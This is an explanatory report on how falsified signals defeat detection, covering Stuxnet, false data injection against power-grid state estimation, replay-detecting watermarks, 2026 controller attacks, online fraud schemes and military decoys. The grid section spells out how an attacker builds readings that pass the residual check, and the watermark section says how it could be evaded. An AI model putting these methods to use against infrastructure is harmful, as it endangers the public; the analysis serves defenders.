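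Others doubt that Stuxnet achieved much. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that it may have helped Iran on balance. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, but believes it was meant to wear centrifuges out gradually and frustrate the engineers. If so, the damage would be hard to distinguish from Iran's ordinary breakages. The plant's records might not show the damage either, because any readings stored during an attack would look normal.

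### False readings that agree with each other

An attacker can also alter live readings instead of replaying old ones, though the untouched sensors may then contradict the altered ones. Power companies routinely check for such contradictions. Their control centres collect readings from meters all over the grid and use them to estimate its condition, according to

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ meter readings, $x$ is the list of $n$ unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, and $e$ is the list of small meter errors. The matrix $H$ gives what each meter should read for a given $x$. It depends on how the power lines are connected and on their electrical properties.

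There are normally more readings than unknowns, so the computer finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that best fits the readings. It then checks the remainder, $z - H\hat{x}$. If one meter is badly wrong, no estimate fits all the readings, and the remainder is large. The computer raises an alarm when the size of the remainder passes a set threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe a way around this check, which they first published in 2009. Suppose the attacker wants the control centre to believe that the state is off by some amount $c$. They add $a = Hc$ to the readings, which is exactly how the readings would change if the state really had shifted by $c$. The best estimate becomes $\hat{x} + c$, and the remainder is

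$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The remainder has not changed at all. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large $c$ is.

In the simplest case, two sensors measure the same quantity. If they are equally accurate, the best estimate is the average of their readings, and the remainder is how far each reading is from that average.

| | Sensor A | Sensor B | Best estimate | Remainder |
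|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine readings | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.0 | +0.1, −0.1 |
| A shifted by 5 | 55.1 | 49.9 | 52.5 | +2.6, −2.6 |
| Both shifted by 5 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.0 | +0.1, −0.1 |

Shifting one sensor makes them disagree. Shifting both makes the estimate wrong by 5, and nothing shows.

The attacker has to know $H$, which is difficult because maintenance and breakdowns often change the grid's layout, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker also has to control every meter whose reading must change, and many of these are in guarded substations. But in simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling ten was usually enough to put a chosen error into one of the unknowns, since each unknown affects only a few meters.

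Protecting some of the meters restricts the attacker, because $a$ must be zero for each one they can't alter. In the example with two sensors, protecting either of them is enough. A grid needs more. If $H_p$ is the part of $H$ that describes the protected meters, the attacker must find a $c$ other than zero with

$$H_p c = 0.$$

An undetectable attack is impossible only if the protected meters could determine the whole state by themselves. This takes at least $n$ carefully chosen meters, about 300 in the test grid. Protecting fewer meters still rules out every attack that depends on changing a protected one, but some other undetectable attack will remain.

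The result depends on a simplified, linear model of the grid, which becomes less accurate for large networks. Liu and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, and they also note that experienced operators might spot something the program misses.

### A secret variation in the commands

Checking whether readings agree with each other does not expose a replay, because genuine readings recorded at the same moment still agree when played back. But recorded readings don't change with what the plant is doing now. In 2009 the engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a test based on this, in which the defender adds small, secret random changes to the commands and looks for their effect in the readings.

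For example, suppose a controller nudges a pump up or down slightly every second, at random. Let $w_t$ be $+1$ for a nudge up and $-1$ for a nudge down. If we ignore any delay, the flow reading differs from its usual level by

$$y_t = g\,w_t + v_t,$$

where $g$ is the effect of a nudge and $v_t$ is random noise. The monitor multiplies each $y_t$ by the matching $w_t$ and takes the average. If the readings are live, the average comes out close to $g$. If they are a recording, it comes out close to zero, because the recording contains only the effects of old nudges, which have nothing to do with the current ones.

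The nudges can be too small for anyone watching a screen to notice, for example if $g$ is 0.5 and the noise is typically about 2. Over 400 readings, however, the typical error of the average is only $2/\sqrt{400} = 0.1$, so 0.5 is easy to tell from zero. At one reading a second, that takes less than seven minutes. Halving the nudges would disturb the process less but make the test four times as long.

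The test is good at exposing a plain replay, but it misses some other attacks. If an attacker adds 5 to every live reading, the readings still respond to the nudges, so the average does not change. Stuxnet's valve attack also intercepted the commands on their way to the valves. Code in that position could read each nudge and fake the response, though the attacker would need a good model of the plant. The alarm also has to reach the operators by a route that the attacker doesn't control.

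### Incidents since Stuxnet

Later attackers have mostly used simpler methods. In late 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, broke into at least 75 industrial devices in the US and put a political message on their screens, which made the attack obvious to operators. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported that intruders had manipulated a tank gauge at an oil and gas company, setting off false alarms, whereas Stuxnet had shown operators normal readings during its attack.

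The attacks of 2026 were closer to Stuxnet. The FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five other US bodies describe them in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Since at least March, attackers had been using the internet to reach controllers in water, energy and local government facilities and manipulate the data on operators' displays. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without operators being warned. In one case, they overrode the parts of a controller's program that kept the process within safe limits but left the parts that ran it, so the plant would presumably have seemed to be working normally.

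The agencies attribute the attacks to an Iranian-affiliated group. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, identifies the group as CyberAv3ngers. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the attackers needed no custom malware and probably connected with ordinary engineering software, so their traffic could look like authorised work. For one maker's controllers, the agencies recommend using a physical switch on the device that blocks remote reprogramming.

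These attacks count as documented because official bodies have stated that the displays were falsified. But the advisory omits the victims' names, what the operators saw, for how long, and whether the false values were invented or recorded. Several teams have published analyses of Stuxnet's code, and no other known case of falsified operator displays is documented in nearly as much detail.

Attacks on plants are much more common than attacks that also fake normal readings. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports CISA's count for July 2026, and Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* describes an attack that disrupted utilities in more than 30 Minnesota communities on 26 and 27 July. Most attackers probably don't need to fake normal readings, because locking operators out or switching off an alarm is easier. Successful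 fakes may also go unreported, because owners are likely to blame the equipment if it breaks while the screens show nothing wrong.

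## How do fraudsters feed false signals to fraud detection systems?

Fraudsters mostly send false signals from their own devices. An online bank or shop judges its customers largely by data that their phones and computers send, whereas Stuxnet's makers had to get code into a controller before they could replace its readings. When someone logs in or pays, a fraud detection program may receive details of the device and browser, a network address that gives a rough location, a GPS position, and the rhythm of typing and mouse movements. Someone opening an account may also have to show their face to the camera. The main data from the company's own records is the account history, such as past payments and usual login times.

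None of these signals proves who is at the keyboard. The program can only weigh how much more common a signal $x$ is among honest customers than among fraudsters:

$$\text{weight of } x = \frac{P(x \mid \text{honest})}{P(x \mid \text{fraud})}.$$

Suppose 95% of honest logins come from a device the bank has seen before, but only 5% of fraudulent ones do. A familiar device then multiplies the odds that a login is honest by 19. If fraudsters learn to imitate familiar devices in 60% of their logins, the same signal multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, even though the program recognises devices as well as it did before.

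### Stolen device profiles: Genesis Market

Genesis Market, a criminal website that opened in March 2018, sold data that let fraudsters imitate a victim's computer. Its operators collected the data from computers infected with malicious software and packaged it separately for each computer. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2023) explains that many packages included a "fingerprint", a group of identifiers that websites use to recognise a trusted device. The buyer also received the victim's passwords and a browser extension that made the package easier to use. A bank that counted the right password and the familiar device as two separate pieces of evidence would have been too confident, because both came from the same infection.

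The packages were cheap. One buyer in Buffalo, New York, paid about $105, or $5 per computer, for 21 packages containing some 778 stolen credentials, according to the Justice Department (2024). By May 2022 the market had about 59,000 user accounts, whose owners had deposited more than $8 million, an average of roughly $136 per account. These sums are what criminals spent on stolen data, and are weak evidence of how much they went on to steal with it.

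The FBI investigated the market by buying about 115 packages from it, starting in September 2018. Agents showed the passwords they had bought to computer owners in Wisconsin, who confirmed that the passwords were theirs. Agents also traced bitcoin payments to the companies that hosted the site, and foreign police helped them copy its main server in December 2020 and its replacement in May 2022. The servers held the users' purchase histories, which the buyers could not edit. The Justice Department's *Genesis Market Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* announced the seizure of 11 web addresses in April 2023, and CBS News reported the arrest of nearly 120 suspected users.

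### Simulated viewers: Methbot

Advertisers pay for online video ads according to how often people see them, so companies that sell advertising space look for signs that a viewer is human. Between September 2014 and December 2016, Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian who ran a supposed advertising network, sold ad views that no human had made. The scheme became known as Methbot.

The Justice Department's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* describes how more than 2,000 rented servers loaded real ads on blank pages and falsely labeled them as pages of the New York Times and thousands of other publishers. The servers imitated a person moving a mouse, scrolling, and stopping a video halfway, and they appeared to be logged in to Facebook or Google. The number of clicks varied at random, so the activity lacked the exact repetition that might have given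 away Stuxnet's 21-second loop.

A server in a data centre can normally be recognised by its network address. Zhukov leased more than 765,000 addresses, registered them in the names of large American internet providers, and put false locations for them into the databases that advertisers use to look addresses up. When an advertiser looked up one of these addresses, both the address and the information about it came from Zhukov.

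White Ops, a company that detects advertising fraud, noticed a spike in automated traffic to some of its video clients in October 2016, according to Digiday's *The fraud fighter*. Fortune (2016) reports that the company had watched a simple bot change and grow over September and October. The volume of traffic seems to have drawn the company's attention more than any flaw in individual views.

Estimates of the takings differ enormously. Krebs on Security (2016) explains that White Ops multiplied the number of false views Methbot could produce by an average price of $13 per thousand. For 300 million views a day, this gives

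$$300{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{\$13}{1{,}000} = \$3.9 \text{ million a day},$$

which is inside the company's published range of $2.6 million to $5.2 million. Prosecutors put the victims' payments at just over $7 million for the whole scheme. Two months at the bottom of White Ops' range would have come to about $156 million. The White Ops figure describes what Methbot could have earned if someone had bought every view, although Digiday later reported it as money that advertisers had spent. Prosecutors may have missed some payments, but their total is the better guide to what Zhukov and his partners took.

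### False phone locations: ride-hailing drivers

Ride-hailing apps raise fares where demand is high and queue waiting drivers at airports. They get each driver's position from the driver's own phone. According to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Charged in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme to Defraud Rideshare Customers*, between November 2018 and August 2024 two men in New York and New Jersey sold more than 800 drivers altered phones that could report a false position. The false position came from software on the phone rather than a counterfeit radio signal. A ship's crew can similarly enter a false position into their AIS unit.

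Prosecutors said the drivers made about $40 million, an average of roughly $50,000 each, with phones that cost $600 according to MotorBiscuit. Some of this came from a second app on the phones, Screwber, rather than from false positions. Screwber showed drivers the destination and approximate fare before they accepted a trip, so they could turn down the poor ones. Passengers paid unwarranted surge prices, and honest drivers lost good trips.

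When prosecutors announced the charges, they quoted the sellers' own messages, including one in which a seller compared Screwber to a drug that gives users withdrawal symptoms. Both men later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, according to a news report summarised in GDELT Cloud's *Developers of NYC 'Screwber' app sentenced to 2 years* (2026). In a separate case in Massachusetts, the Justice Department alleged that a group had combined false locations with driver accounts opened in stolen names. The department reports that a jury convicted one member of fraud and identity theft, and that he received 70 months in prison.

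### False faces, and what generative AI has changed

A bank that opens accounts online usually asks for a picture of an identity card and a picture or video of the applicant's face, then checks that the two match. Fraudsters in Hong Kong have falsified both inputs.

In 2023 police arrested six people who had used an AI face-swap program when lenders asked for a face check. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that the group used identity cards stolen from at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts and make up to 90 loan applications to 20 lenders. Only four applications succeeded, for a total of HK$200,000 (about US$26,000). Clifford Lo reported in the South China Morning Post that police had not seen deepfakes used against lenders before.

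A group that police broke up in October 2025 instead replaced the portraits on identity cards that their owners had reported lost, according to the Hong Kong government. The group sent the altered card pictures to banks with selfies. The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22* reports that 19 of the group's 23 account applications succeeded. The group obtained only about HK$220,000 in loans and credit cards, but about HK$190 million passed through 18 dummy accounts, so accounts in other people's names were probably worth far more for moving money than for borrowing it.

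As in the power-grid case, two readings still agree if an attacker shifts them together. The applicant supplies both the card and the face, so a match between them doesn't prove that the card belongs to the applicant. After a similar case, Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told the South China Morning Post that banks had no way to verify every resident's face. Experts urged banks to use the government's identity database, which an applicant can't alter. Checking it could presumably also have shown that the cards were lost.

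The 2023 figures give some idea of how generative AI makes fraud easier. Each of the eight stolen cards yielded an average of nearly seven accounts and eleven loan applications. Without the software, the group would have needed people who looked like the cardholders, and would have risked sending the same faces to lender after lender. Checking identities has become harder for banks, because a check that once needed only two pictures now also needs a connection to outside records.

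The rise from four successes in 90 attempts to 19 in 23 two years later doesn't show that the fakes became much better. The first figure is for loans, which lenders refuse for many reasons besides doubts about a face, and the second is for accounts. The 2023 group also had little trouble opening accounts. Police caught both groups, and more careful ones may do better.

### Workers who were somewhere else: the laptop farms

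Companies often send new remote employees a laptop and assume that the employee is where the laptop is. North Korean IT workers, using the names of real Americans, had these laptops sent to accomplices in the US. The accomplices kept the laptops running at home and installed software that let the workers control them from China and elsewhere.

Here the technical signals were mostly true. The company's own laptop was connected to the internet in an American house, but the assumption about who was using it was false. A more accurate location signal would only have reinforced the wrong conclusion.

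Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known laptop farms from her home in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Agents who searched the house in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops, each labelled with its associated company and identity. Each employer could see only its own laptop at an ordinary address. If the employers had compared delivery addresses, they would have found that many of their software engineers appeared to live in the same house.

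Chapman was sentenced to eight and a half years. The Justice Department also announced searches of 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states. In May 2026 its *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reported the seventh and eighth prison sentences for American hosts in five months. The two men's schemes affected nearly 70 companies. In one, employers paid more than $250,000 in wages for work by North Koreans, then spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems.

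### Why the contest keeps moving

A fraudster who tries a new trick usually finds out within minutes whether it worked, but the company may not find out for weeks, until a customer notices a strange payment or a borrower fails to repay. Suppose a trick gets 100 frauds a day past a bank's detection program, customers take 30 days to report them, and the bank needs another week to retrain the program. By then 3,700 frauds have gone through, and the fraudsters can start testing the retrained program the day the bank starts using it.

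Fraudsters can also afford to fail. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a check stops 95% of attempts, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Linking the attempts would help, but this is difficult when they go to different companies. The 90 loan applications in Hong Kong went to 20 lenders, an average of four or five each.

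The training data have gaps as well as delays. A detection program learns from past cases that someone has labelled as fraud or honest, and a fraud that nobody noticed goes in as honest. Imagine 1,000 frauds, of which the bank eventually discovers 700. A program that catches 630 of those appears to catch 90%. If it misses all of the other 300, the true figure is 63%, and training has taught it that those 300 are what honest customers look like. Blocked payments cause the opposite problem. Once the bank has stopped a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was honest, unless the customer complains. (Fraud is also rare, so even a good program can raise more false alarms than true ones.)

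The court records contain some examples of fraudsters adapting. The men who sold altered phones to drivers kept the phones on old versions of the ride-hailing app, because newer versions had security features that could detect the software that faked locations. They also warned drivers not to overuse the false locations. Soon after the FBI copied Genesis Market's server, the site went offline and came back on different servers.

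Most of the schemes ran for years before anyone stopped them:

| Scheme | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Market | March 2018 to April 2023 | 5 years |
| Methbot | September 2014 to December 2016 | 2 years 3 months |
| Altered phones for drivers | November 2018 to August 2024 | 5 years 9 months |
| Hong Kong face swaps | September 2022 to July 2023 | 10 months |
| Laptop farm in New York | June 2020 to August 2024 | 4 years 2 months |

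Some of these periods include time when investigators already knew about the scheme. The FBI was investigating Genesis Market by August 2018, five months after it opened, and needed the rest of the time to find the servers and identify users. But a company waiting for confirmed cases to train its fraud detection program on would have waited a long time for some of them.

### Does detection pay for itself?

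Fraud detection probably helps, even though it misses a lot. In the 2023 Hong Kong case, the four successful loans averaged HK$50,000. If the other 86 applications were for similar amounts, lenders lost HK$200,000 and avoided losing about HK$4.3 million. Fraud detection didn't prevent all of that loss, because some of those applications would have failed an ordinary credit check anyway.

UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, put losses from unauthorised fraud (payments the customer did not approve) at £722 million in 2024. It reported that banks had stopped another £1.45 billion, about two-thirds of what fraudsters attempted. That share probably overstates the banks' success, because a fraudster who fails twice and then succeeds adds two attempts to the amount prevented, even though only one theft was intended. The figures exclude scams in which customers are persuaded to send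 the money themselves, where the device, location and typing are all genuine.

Detection also shortens the useful life of stolen data. Genesis Market charged more for recently infected computers, presumably because victims change their passwords and websites stop trusting old devices. Fraudsters therefore have to keep buying new data.

Some of the best checks are old-fashioned, such as vetting applicants closely and meeting them in person. The North Korean workers in the Chapman case also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies and generally failed, perhaps because agencies vet applicants more closely. A private company could ask each new remote employee to come in once with an identity card. An accomplice might come instead, but the same person could hardly do so for dozens of employees. In the New York case, the clean-up cost more than $1 million across some 64 companies, or about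 $15,000 each, which is much more than a plane ticket to bring an employee in.

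## How well do decoys fool military surveillance?

Decoys can make an enemy waste weapons and overstate the damage it has done, but there are few reliable counts of how often they succeed. Unlike a fraudster who sends false signals, someone who deploys a decoy fakes the object itself and leaves the sensor's data accurate.

Decoys can make an enemy waste a response, such as a missile fired at a plywood launcher, and lose confidence in its true detections. Suppose a force has 20 real launchers and sets out 40 dummies that look the same from the air. Each launcher the enemy finds then has only a one-in-three chance of being real. The enemy can fire at everything and use three missiles for each real launcher, or hold fire and spare the real ones.

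### Igloo White and the truck noises

From late 1967 to the end of 1972, the US Air Force ran Igloo White, a network of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads in Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes the sensors. Acoustic sensors, adapted from naval buoys, hung in the trees or stuck in the ground and picked up vehicles and voices. Seismic sensors, the most common type, detected vibrations from trucks and people, but also from thunder, rain and frogs. A chemical "people sniffer" responded to sweat and urine.

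Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched them to a map. The sensors lay in strings along the roads, so a convoy set them off one after another. If two sensors a distance $L$ apart responded with a delay of $\Delta t$, the convoy's speed was

$$v = \frac{L}{\Delta t}.$$

For example, trucks that covered 400 metres in 80 seconds were moving at 5 metres a second, so they should reach a point 3 km further on in ten minutes. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. They bombed the zone where the trucks were expected to be, because the sensors could not show each truck's exact position.

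Bombing in response to sounds gives the enemy a reason to fake them, and there are several stories that the North Vietnamese did. The magazine reports that they drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, but gives no source. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, says they "perhaps" played recordings of trucks, citing books published after the war. Both stories are plausible, but neither counts as documented.

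There is better evidence that the North Vietnamese found the sensors. The Air Force played a Senate committee a tape of a work crew chopping down a tree to reach one.

Dummy guns are also well documented. The CIA's *Communist Defense Aerial Surveillance* describes fake anti-aircraft guns in North Vietnam, probably wooden frames with poles for barrels, some of them partly camouflaged to look more convincing. These are only the dummies that analysts recognised, since any that fooled them would have been recorded as real guns.

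A recording played through one loudspeaker could have set off a nearby microphone, but imitating a convoy would have meant triggering several sensors in the right order and at the right intervals, and shaking the ground as well. *Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), a wartime Air Force report, cites a study that found the sensors' truck counts "amazingly close" to what airborne observers saw. The result suggests false triggering was not widespread, at least on roads the observers could also see, although the Air Force had an interest in that finding.

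Roads without sensors were a bigger problem. In 1971 the sensor strings covered only about 3.5% of the motorable roads in Laos. The next year North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail undetected, and an Air Force analyst concluded that much of the traffic had probably used routes the Americans didn't know about.

### How many trucks did the bombing destroy?

The Seventh Air Force, which ran the bombing, claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. It first claimed 20,926 for the season from October 1970 to April 1971, then cut that figure by about 1,500. Yet its own intelligence analysts estimated that only about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. By that count, North Vietnam would have lost the equivalent of the whole fleet about six times in under seven months, when it had been acquiring fewer than 6,000 trucks a year.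 Repeat hits on repaired trucks would explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

General Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later rejected the claim. He said claims had at times been twice the total number of trucks. Gunship crews tried to record their hits on video, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and photo interpreters could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. A hit did not necessarily destroy the truck.

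The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the pilots' claims by 75%, which would leave about 5,200 trucks for that season. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the discount arbitrary and quotes the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who partly defends the original claims because he found that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. But Nalty points out that most of the Soviet trucks ordered in 1971 arrived at least six weeks before the invasion of March 1972. North Vietnam may have bought them for the invasion rather than to replace losses on the trail.

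Decoys probably explain little of this gap. Crews attacking at night over jungle could not easily see what they had hit, and they had a reason to overcount. One unit commander suspected that airborne observers were telling their superiors what they wanted to hear.

The cost per truck depends heavily on the true number. Nalty reports that the surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion, plus about $200 million a year to run. Over five years that is roughly $2.7 billion, or $58,000 for each truck claimed. If the 75% discount was right, the cost was more than $230,000 a truck, not counting the bombs and the strike aircraft.

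### Kosovo in 1999

In spring 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to force its army out of Kosovo. A pilot who flew in the campaign, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalls staying above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft guns and missiles. Serbian armour was hard to find from that height, and decoys became more common as the war went on.

When the war ended, the Pentagon announced large numbers of destroyed vehicles and guns. Investigators then searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. In May 2000 Newsweek published figures from one of their reports, which Democracy Now!'s *serbian historian responds to pentagon report* sets beside the original claims:

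| | Claimed by the Pentagon | Verifiably destroyed, according to Newsweek |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 20 |

The investigators found evidence for only 58 of 744 "confirmed" strikes, according to *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000).

Newsweek alleged that the Air Force had suppressed the report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* describes the report as a working draft, dated 3 August 1999, from the team that studied mobile targets. The same magazine's *True Blue* (2000) argues that the draft could not give the total because it covered only equipment still in Kosovo.

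NATO had published its own assessment in September 1999. A British defence minister's summary in Hansard (2000) said that NATO had hit 93 tanks and self-propelled guns, and had physical evidence that 26 of them (14 tanks and 12 guns) were destroyed. The two sides therefore agree about the 14 tanks but disagree about the 67 vehicles that NATO counted without a wreck.

The Independent reported how NATO arrived at its total. Its team visited 429 locations and examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

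| Finding | Reports |
|---|---|
| Wreck confirmed on site | 26 |
| Accepted on other evidence from several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate of another report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

NATO said that the Serbs had removed damaged vehicles for repair or spare parts. Armies do this, but the claim is hard to refute because there is no wreck to find whether a tank was removed or never hit. A letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine objects that the Air Force has offered this explanation ever since Allied teams failed to find enough wrecks in Normandy. It also quotes the investigators' view that pilots had probably mistaken other military vehicles, and many civilian ones, for tanks or armoured carriers.

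Without the duplicates there were 162 strikes, of which nine, or about 6%, hit decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 43%. The true figure is probably closer to 6%, since a strike could also go unconfirmed because the bomb missed or the target was a lorry. The decoy counts include only dummy tanks and self-propelled guns.

Fisk (1999), in *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, reports that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving Kosovo in the first stage of the Serbian withdrawal. We can't tell from this how many tanks NATO hit without knowing how many were there at the start.

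### Dummy launchers and decoy aircraft in Ukraine and Iran

In 2022 Ukraine set out wooden decoys of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. The Washington Post reported in August that Russian drones had spotted the decoys and relayed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which had fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them in a few weeks. The number came from Ukrainian officials, who had good reason to make the decoys sound effective.

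Russia had the opposite incentive. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the US had sent. If the diplomat was right, that claim was false, but some of the people behind it may have believed it, since a drone operator who watches a missile destroy a convincing decoy will report a destroyed launcher.

Russia later used flying decoys. In November 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than half of the drones Russia was sending against Ukraine were unarmed. The decoys were cheap, made from materials such as plywood and foam. Ukrainian air defence crews could not easily tell them from armed drones on radar, so they had to shoot at both or risk letting an armed one through.

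The US has used a more sophisticated decoy against Iran, the ADM-160, a small unmanned aircraft that can look like a full-sized warplane on radar. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, call wreckage from September the clearest evidence yet that American forces are using it there. Such a decoy can lead a defender to waste missiles on it, or to switch on a radar and reveal the radar's location. The wreckage is good evidence that the US used the decoy, but it doesn't show how Iran's air defences reacted.

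Iran says its decoys have worked. *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, examined footage of American strikes and described the targets as empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Iranian officials would know what they had deployed, but they would also gain from saying the US had bombed worthless targets, whether or not it was true. A decoy that fools a pilot should be hard for anyone else to identify in footage of the strike, so the footage does little to confirm the claim.

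Cheap armed drones can have some of the same effect as decoys, because an interceptor fired at a drone is no longer available for a missile. Turse (2026) reports in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* that Iran was attacking with a mix of drones and advanced ballistic missiles while the US ran short of interceptors.

### Comparing the cost of a decoy and a missile

Let $c$ be the cost of a decoy, $R$ the cost of the weapon an enemy might fire at it, and $p$ the chance that the decoy draws one. On average, the enemy wastes more than the decoy cost if

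$$pR > c.$$

Inflatech, a Czech company that makes inflatable launchers and tanks, said in 2023 that its decoys cost between $10,000 and $100,000. Forbes Ukraine estimated in 2022 that a Kalibr missile cost $6.5 million. At those prices, even the most expensive decoy is worth buying if it has more than a 1.5% chance of drawing a missile:

$$\frac{\$100{,}000}{\$6{,}500{,}000} \approx 0.015.$$

The estimate of the missile's cost may be much too high. If a Kalibr cost only $1 million, the decoy would need a 10% chance of drawing one to justify its own cost, which still seems achievable for a good copy placed where enemy drones watch. The ten missiles that Ukrainian officials reported would have cost Russia between $10 million and $65 million.

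This leaves out the crew and transport a decoy needs. It also leaves out the main benefit, that a real launcher may survive because the missile was fired at the decoy instead.

The calculation is more complicated for air defence. An interceptor may cost far more than the drone it destroys and still be worth firing, because the drone might have hit a power station. Price also matters less once stocks run low, since a country can't buy interceptors that nobody has built yet.

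### Telling decoys from real targets

A real vehicle has a warm engine, reflects radar in a particular way and moves. A plywood copy may match only the shape, so forces compare several kinds of evidence before they shoot. The AC-130 gunships that hunted trucks in Laos carried a low-light television camera, an infrared sensor and a device that could detect truck engines from ten miles away.

The Air Force tested a similar idea on the ground in 1971. It dropped 44 sensors beside its existing ones to pick up the radio pulses from a petrol engine's ignition, which a recording of truck noise would not produce. In truck parks, analysts used the engine sensors to decide when to listen through the microphones, and identified about eight times as many trucks per minute of listening as when they switched microphones on at random. But the engine sensors could not detect diesel vehicles, and lightning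 set off some false alarms.

Suppose an infrared camera provides a second check on the same 20 launchers and 40 dummies, and it rejects 80% of the dummies and 5% of the launchers. That leaves 19 launchers and 8 dummies, so about 70% of the remaining targets are real, up from 33%. The improvement disappears if the dummies are warm too. American military engineers have designed heaters that imitate a jeep's warmth and folding metal reflectors that imitate a bridge on radar. These additions make each decoy more expensive, so a defender can put out fewer of them.

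Watching a target for longer also helps. A launcher that never moves, fires or receives supplies is probably a dummy. But a real launcher may drive away during the wait, which gives commanders a reason to shoot early.

Automated target recognition programs speed up the search by picking out likely targets from images or other sensor data. They can also compare far more pictures of the same place than human analysts could, which should help to expose a decoy launcher that never moves. But a program that recognises launchers mainly by their outline will misidentify a wooden one with the right outline as real. A hundred drones carrying the same program will all make the same mistake, whereas some of a hundred human analysts might have doubts. An enemy who captures one of the drones may also be able to test decoys against it in advance.

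Analysts can also save time by dropping a check. Igloo White's analysts originally listened for truck parks through hidden microphones, then used photographs or observers in aircraft to fix the coordinates for a strike. In July 1971 they introduced a system that let them call in strikes based on sound alone. They had called in two by the end of that month, with unknown results.

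## What catches falsified data, and does signing it help?

Investigators usually expose falsified data because the readings are physically impossible, an independent record contradicts them, the falsifier's tools left a trace, somebody made a suspicious amount of money, or an insider talked. A falsifier can easily avoid some of these. Digital signatures make it much harder to forge data or edit it later, but a signed reading can still be false if someone has tampered with whatever the sensor measures.

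### Five ways of getting caught

| What gave it away | Case | Cost of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | The tanker Hyperion, repeatedly shown on land (probable falsification) | Very little: a false track that stays on water at normal speed |
| Independent record | The tanker Tivy Gold, missing from eleven radar images | High: no long false tracks, since satellites pass every few days |
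| Traces of the tools | False warship tracks with the same pattern in their messages | Little, once the falsifier knows what the pattern is |
| Unusual gains | The bet on the Paris temperature, $21,398 on a $119 stake (suspected tampering) | Most of the winnings, or the trouble of spreading them over many accounts |
| Informants | The Colorado farmhand who reported the rain gauge scheme | Working alone and reaching far fewer gauges; hush money failed |

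The easiest checks to run are mostly the easiest to beat. A program needs only a ship's track to test for impossible speeds, so it can test every ship in the world, but a falsifier who knows the limit can stay below it. Looking for traces left by falsification tools has a similar weakness, which gives investigators a reason not to publish everything they look for.

Checking data against an independent record takes more effort, but it makes falsification much harder to hide. The falsifier has to corrupt a second record that someone else controls, or operate where none exists. Volkswagen's engineers benefited for years from the lack of such a record.

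Unusual gains are hard to avoid because they are usually the purpose of the scheme. But they also cast suspicion on people who were merely lucky, such as honest farmers who collected insurance for the same fake drought. An informant can explain who did it and why, which a radar image can't show. But informants come forward late, if at all, and often for money. The Colorado farmhand became a whistleblower three and a half years after the last tampering in the criminal case.

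### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 report in 1,000 is false, and a test catches 90% of false reports and flags 1% of true ones. Out of 100,000 reports, 100 are false, and the test catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 true reports. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%.$$

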